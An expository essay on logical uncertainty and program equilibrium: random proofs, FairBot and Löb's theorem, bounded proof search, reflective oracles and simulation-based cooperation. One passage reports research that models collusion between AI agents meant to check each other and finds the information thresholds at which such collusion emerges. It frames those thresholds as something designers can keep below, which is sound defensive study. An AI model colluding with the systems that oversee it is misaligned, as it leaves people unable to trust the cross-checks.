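This alone would make the agent too willing to guess when it could calculate. Suppose someone offers $10 for a correct guess at the digit's parity, and the agent has time to compute it. "Even" wins in one theory and "odd" in the other, so either guess is worth $5, and the agent has no reason to do the calculation. Slepnev borrows a fix from Wei Dai, in which the agent chooses a program to run instead of a move. The program "compute the digit and guess accordingly" wins $10 in both theories. Each theory has a short proof of this, because the parity is an axiom and the proof does not have to repeat the calculation.

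*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* reports that this version handles both the mugging and the straight bet, given a suitable prior over theories. Its success therefore depends largely on the choice of prior.

### Wei Dai's bargaining problem

In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, Wei Dai shows how much can depend on that choice. One agent cares only about the number of paperclips in the universe, and another only about the number of staples. Omega uses the millionth digit of π to decide which of them gets control:

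| Millionth digit | Who gets control | What the universe can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Even | staples agent | 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples |
| Odd | paperclips agent | 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples |

Omega announces that the digit is odd, and the paperclips agent confirms it. The staples agent then asks for control. It argues that before either of them knew the digit, both would have agreed to hand over control, because a 50% chance of 10^20 is far better than a 50% chance of 10^10. But handing over control now yields no paperclips.

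With equal weights on the "even" and "odd" theories, random proofs support the staples agent, provided they predict that it would have given up control if the digit had been even. With all the weight on PA, the paperclips agent keeps control. If the "even" theory has weight w, the deal is worth w × 10^20 paperclips and keeping control is worth (1 − w) × 10^10, so the deal is better whenever w is above about one in ten billion.

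Dai asked how far this should go, since one could also imagine a deal made without knowing that 1 + 1 = 2. Nesov first replied that both agents know the digit, so the paperclips agent should decide on that basis and keep everything. Dai then asked whether the agent, before computing the digit, should replace itself with one that would hand over control. Nesov eventually wrote, "I don't know what is the correct decision in this situation anymore." Random proofs don't answer the question either, because the method takes the weights on the theories as an input.

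In Dai's practical version, two people are building an AI together and negotiating over its goals. They can agree on a compromise now, or have the AI work one out later, when it knows more about what each goal would require.

The random-proof method treats the other agent as a fixed program. If the staples agent is making the same kind of prediction in return, each agent must also predict the other's prediction.

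### Counting truth assignments instead of proofs

In *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* (2014), Vanessa Kosoy uses a different model, essentially one that Fallenstein had proposed earlier. A fair coin toss decides whether each statement is called true or false. If the result contains a contradiction of length at most L, all the coins are tossed again. A statement's probability is its chance of being called true in an assignment with no such contradiction. Short theorems get probability 1, and statements longer than L get 1/2 because they are too long to appear in such a contradiction.

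Suppose B is a copy of A, and L is large enough to prove that their moves match but too small to prove what A does. Of the four possible outcomes of the coins for "A() = C" and "B() = C", only the two in which the coins agree remain. Given that A cooperates, B therefore cooperates with probability 1. As L grows, it eventually becomes large enough to prove what A does. If A defects, "A() = C" then has probability 0, and the conditional probability is undefined. Kosoy therefore evaluates each move at the largest L that still gives it a positive probability.

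This treats spurious proofs differently from the random draw. In the earlier case, where B always cooperates, suppose each contradiction is as long as the corresponding proof. For L from 20 to 22, B cooperates with probability 1 if A does. At 23, the spurious proof becomes available and rules out "A() = C", so Kosoy stops at 22 and gets 1, whereas the random draw gives 8/9.

If the spurious proof had 20 bits and the natural one 23, Kosoy's rule would stop at 19 bits and give 1/2, whereas random proofs would give the absurd conclusion a probability of 8/9. Kosoy's rule is better here because being ignorant is better than being confidently wrong. It does not help with Eisenstat's counterexample, where the misleading proof does not rule out the agent's move and so determines the payoff long before L is large enough to stop the analysis.

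Counting assignments also takes much more computation. There can be about two million statements of at most 20 bits, which would allow about 10^631,000 truth assignments, while random draws find a 20-bit proof in about a million tries.

Demski doubted that the probabilities of undecidable statements converge as L grows. Let X be such a statement, and let Z be a new statement. "Z", "Z implies not X" and "X" cannot all be true, which rules out a quarter of the assignments where X is true and none of those where it is false. If X had probability 1/2, it now has 3/7. "Z implies X" has the opposite effect, and there are always more statements to use as Z. Kosoy replied that if the axioms don't mention X, these effects come in matching pairs at about the same L and should roughly cancel, but neither Kosoy nor Demski had a proof.

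Kosoy did not need convergence for undecidable statements, because a program can compute the payoffs, so a large enough L settles them. In a later version of the theory, Kosoy replaced the coin tosses with Slepnev and Christiano's random proofs.

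## Two agents that predict each other

If B is also predicting A, then A's probability that B cooperates depends on B's probability that A cooperates, which depends in turn on A's. If each program instead runs the other and copies its move, A's run of B starts a run of A, which starts another run of B, and neither program ever outputs anything. Requiring the predictions to agree with each other is not enough either, because if each program cooperates exactly when it expects the other to, "both cooperate" and "both defect" are equally consistent.

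Two programs can cooperate by comparing source code. A program called CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate and get 2 each. CliqueBot defects against a player who submits any other program, and that player gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. A pair of programs with this property is called a program equilibrium.

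Caspar Oesterheld, who researches these games at Carnegie Mellon University, told Filan in *49*, a 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP, that researchers have arrived at this program independently in several papers since the 1980s. The program is very fragile. If one player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if they differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", both defect because their texts differ. Two copies that differ by a single space would also defect.

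### Cooperation by proof

FairBot looks at what its opponent does instead of how its code is written. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. (For the moment, suppose it can search all proofs, however long.) Two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each is waiting for a proof about the other. They nevertheless cooperate, by an argument that Levine sets out:

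1. Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If PA proves φ, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates. Both then cooperate, so φ is true.
3. PA can verify step 2 from the text of the two programs, so it proves "if φ is provable, then φ".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ.
5. Both searches therefore succeed, and both FairBots cooperate.

Löb's theorem is why an agent took $5 instead of $10. To prove the theorem, assume that PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ", and let ψ be the self-referring sentence "if ψ is provable, then φ".

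1. Suppose PA proves ψ. PA can check that proof, so it also proves "ψ is provable". Together these give φ, so PA proves φ.
2. PA can carry out step 1 itself, so it proves "if ψ is provable, then φ is provable".
3. By assumption, PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ". Combined with step 2, this gives "if ψ is provable, then φ", which is ψ.
4. PA has now proved ψ, so by step 1 it proves φ.

With a contradiction in place of φ, this becomes Gödel's theorem that PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency.

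The argument avoids the regress because it doesn't require tracing one FairBot's search into the other's. FairBot also can't be exploited. It cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent cooperates, and PA proves only true statements about what programs output, so FairBot never gets the payoff of 0.

### Searches that stop

A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, considers a FairBot that searches only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. Two copies of this FairBot cooperate once k is large enough. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

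The proof follows Löb's, with a length limit at each step. In this example, k is a billion, and proving that a proof is valid takes ten times as many characters as the proof itself. (Critch expects the number of characters needed to grow roughly in proportion to the proof's length.) The self-referring sentence ψ is now "if ψ has a proof of at most a million characters, then both programs cooperate".

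1. Suppose ψ has such a proof. PA needs about 10 million more characters to prove that it does. Together these give a proof of cooperation with about 11 million characters.
2. This is well within the billion characters that the programs search. They find the proof and cooperate, which establishes ψ.
3. It remains to show that ψ has a proof of at most a million characters. The reasoning in steps 1 and 2 works for every large k, so one general proof covers all of them. Applying it to a particular k roughly doubles its length and adds the binary digits of k, of which a billion has 30. If the general proof has 100,000 characters, the proof of ψ has about 200,000.

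The terms in the proof's length that depend on k grow only with the number of digits in k, while the search limit is k itself. The proof therefore fits within the limit for every large enough k.

The two programs do not have to be copies of each other, and can be written in different languages and have different search limits. Critch shows that any two programs cooperate if each is written to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other will, as long as both search through long enough proofs and allow extra length when the opponent's program is longer.

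In July 2026 the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof of the bounded theorem while checking a list of open problems for Levine, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since proved in the proof-checking language Lean that two copies cooperate for all large k (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026). Levine lists how large k has to be as an open problem, and notes that an explicit polynomial bound would show what resources are enough for cooperation, whereas the current argument shows only that cooperation is possible.

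### What proof search favors, and what it misses

Löb's theorem can also lead to mutual defection. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. If φ is "both CupodBots defect", the same argument shows that two copies defect, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than FairBot.

Duclaux and colleagues also solved the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot with the same search limit. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code gives CupodBot. In their proof system, the same exchange turns any proof into another of equal length, so the searches either both succeed or both fail. They can't both succeed, because FairBot would then have proved that CupodBot cooperates when CupodBot in fact defects. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

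Proving that a program will cooperate is harder when it cooperates because its own proof search fails. Suppose B searches up to k characters for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against FairBot, B finds no proof and cooperates. To cooperate in return, FairBot must prove within k characters that a search of k characters has failed. Whether such a proof fits depends on an open question about how many characters a theory needs to prove that it has no contradiction of up to n characters.

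No general method can provide such short proofs. Duclaux and colleagues consider a program that searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that it defects. The program cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise. If the search succeeded, the program would cooperate, and the proof would have proved a false statement. So the search fails and the program defects, but no proof of at most k characters shows that it does.

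If the proof that B cooperates is too long for FairBot's search to find, FairBot defects even though B would have cooperated. A program that acted on the probability that B cooperates could do better.

### Uncertainty about which program one faces

The easiest uncertainty to add is about the opponent's identity. Duclaux and colleagues give each program only partial information about which of eight known programs it is facing. A program cooperates if it assigns enough probability to opponents it would cooperate with if it had full information.

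With a required probability of 80% and signals based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Removing 14% of the uncertainty was enough for cooperation when the required probability was 50%, while programs that required certainty needed full information. Duclaux and colleagues use mutual cooperation to model collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check each other, so a designer might want to keep the information below these thresholds.

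Duclaux and colleagues worked out in advance how each pair of fully visible programs would play, except for two pairs whose outcomes they had to assume. These probabilities therefore do not express logical uncertainty, the kind a bettor has when they can read B's code but cannot work out what it does.

### A grain of truth

If A and B play many rounds, each could learn to predict the other with a universal prior. This works if the prior gives positive weight to the process that generates the data, a condition called a grain of truth. If that weight is 2^-100, A's total loss exceeds that of someone who knows the process by at most 100 bits, and A's predictions almost surely converge to the true probabilities. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used this kind of convergence to show that in repeated games, Bayesian players with a grain of truth about each other come close to a Nash equilibrium,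 where no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why the condition is hard to meet when both players are learning. A starts with a list of strategies that B might use and works out its best reply. If that reply is missing from B's list of strategies that A might use, B can add it. But that changes B's beliefs, so B's best reply may change to one that is missing from A's list. If A adds it, A's best reply may change, and so on. The players need a collection of strategies that already contains the best replies to beliefs about which of those strategies the other player is using.

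The universal prior includes every computable process, but not the behavior of an agent that uses the prior to choose its moves. Such an agent has to compare predictions based on the prior, which no program can compute. If A and B both choose their moves this way, each gives the other's true strategy no weight, so nothing like the 100-bit bound applies. Their predictions might still be good, but the convergence theorem no longer guarantees it.

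With an oracle whose answers are fixed, this problem recurs for machines that consult the oracle. A reflective oracle removes the problem by answering questions about machines that may consult it and randomizing its answers in borderline cases.

In one game, A wants to match B's choice of heads or tails, and B wants to choose differently. A asks the oracle whether B plays heads with probability above 1/2 and plays heads if the answer is yes. B asks the same about A and plays heads if the answer is no. If B were more likely to play heads, A would always play heads, and B would then always play tails, which is a contradiction. Assuming that B is more likely to play tails leads to a similar contradiction. The oracle must therefore answer both questions at random with equal odds, so each player plays heads half the time. These are the Nash equilibrium probabilities, and both players' predictions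 are correct.

A reflective oracle sometimes has more than one possible answer. Suppose A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each cooperates if the oracle answers that the other cooperates with probability above 1/2. The oracle's answers can lead both to cooperate, both to defect, or each to cooperate half the time, so consistent mutual prediction does not determine the outcome. If each agent instead cooperates when it can prove that the other does, Löb's theorem implies that both cooperate, but this no longer follows when "provable" is replaced with "probable".

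### Agents that predict themselves

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to give a grain of truth to agents that predict only their surroundings. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends this to agents that also predict their own actions. Such an agent has a Solomonoff prior over "universes", which are machines that generate the whole sequence of the agent's actions and observations, including the effects of any other agents.

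Because one machine generates both, an agent's own move can be evidence about someone else's. Suppose A gives probability q to universes where B always makes the same move as A. In the remaining universes B's move is independent and B cooperates with probability r. If A's move does not itself change q, the expected payoffs are:

- cooperate: 2q + 2r(1 − q)
- defect: q + (2r + 1)(1 − q)

Cooperating is worth 2q − 1 more than defecting, whatever r is, so A cooperates if it thinks B is more likely than not to mirror it. With q = 0.9 and r = 0.5, cooperating is worth 1.9 and defecting 1.1. This is evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them. Causal decision theory ignores the link between A's choice and B's, and recommends defecting even against an exact copy.

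A Solomonoff prior tends to give more weight to universes with similar agents. If describing A takes 1,000 bits, adding an unrelated agent of the same length takes about 1,000 more, but adding a second copy of A might take only 20. The universe with the copy then has about 2^980 times the weight of the universe with that particular unrelated agent. This does not make B likely to be a copy of A, because there are so many possible unrelated agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that under a Solomonoff prior over universes, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

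The main theorem concerns agents that choose their best action under this prior. A machine with a reflective oracle can run these agents, including their planning over an unlimited future. If several of these agents share an environment that such a machine can also run, the resulting universe is already in the prior. Each agent then has a grain of truth about the others and about itself, and the agents' predictions of what will actually happen converge to the true probabilities.

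The agents therefore approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's strategy is the best one given its own beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. The theorem uses a version of this equilibrium that allows agents to have private but correlated observations.

This condition is very weak. Suppose A and B defect in every round, and each believes that cooperating even once would give it a payoff of 0 forever. Defecting is then each agent's best reply, and both correctly predict that the other will defect. Since neither ever cooperates, neither discovers that its belief is false. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that any deterministic strategies in any environment form a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. The same holds for the corresponding version of Nash equilibrium.

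Accurate mutual prediction therefore does not guarantee cooperation, even between copies. It corrects beliefs about what the other agent does, but not about what that agent would have done after a move that never occurs. Spurious proofs are possible for the same reason. Exploration could help, because an agent that sometimes tries other moves can discover that its beliefs about them are false. The paper leaves adapting existing exploration methods to these agents for future work.

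### What the oracle assumes

The theorem requires all the agents and their environment to use the same reflective oracle, which no program can compute. If a program has some probability of never answering, the oracle may assign that probability to either output, so part of the prediction may not depend on how simple any hypothesis is.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers questions only about the predictions of a universal mixture over machines that use the same oracle. Like Solomonoff's prior, the mixture leaves out the probability of never answering. The paper proves that such an inductor exists for every suitable prior, but not that it is unique. All agents must share one prior, and each can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, so they can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.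 Agents with a reflective oracle can have different priors and make unlimited plans.

### A market price for the opponent's move

Logical induction needs no oracle, and its general guarantees have been proved. Levine proposes using the probability it assigns to "the opponent cooperates" in a game, but this is only a suggestion so far. Levine gives no rule for choosing a move from that probability and proves nothing about what two such agents would do.

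Suppose both programs consult the same market on the same day and cooperate if a ticket on the other's cooperation costs more than 90 cents. If the price is near a dollar, both cooperate and the tickets pay out, and if it is near zero, both defect and the tickets are worthless. A trader has nothing to gain at either price, so the logical induction criterion seems to allow both. As with the reflective oracle, nothing here guarantees cooperation the way Löb's theorem does for agents that search for proofs.

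As in the game against a copy, agent A needs two prices for "B cooperates" to maximize its payoff: p given that A cooperates, and q given that A defects. Cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2q + 1, so A should cooperate only if p exceeds q by more than one half. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.4. But if A nearly always defects, the market gets very little evidence about p. The price of "A cooperates" is then close to zero, so p is a ratio of two tiny prices. If p is too low, A could keep defecting and never test it, much like the embedded agents with their false beliefs.

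### Simulation with a random stop

Oesterheld's approach uses neither proofs nor prices. It fixes the simulation that never ended by having the program cooperate without simulating anything, with some small probability ε. Otherwise, the program simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. With ε = 0.05, a chain of copies simulating each other ends after 20 programs on average. The last one cooperates, and every program above it copies that move, so two such programs always cooperate.

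The random stop does little harm. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program gets 0.95 on average instead of 1, because it cooperates one time in twenty. The defector gets 1.10, far less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. Unlike FairBot, Oesterheld's program can be exploited, but only rarely, and it doesn't rely on Löb's theorem or need an enormous search limit. It must run its opponent, so it is practical only if the opponent's computation is short enough to repeat.
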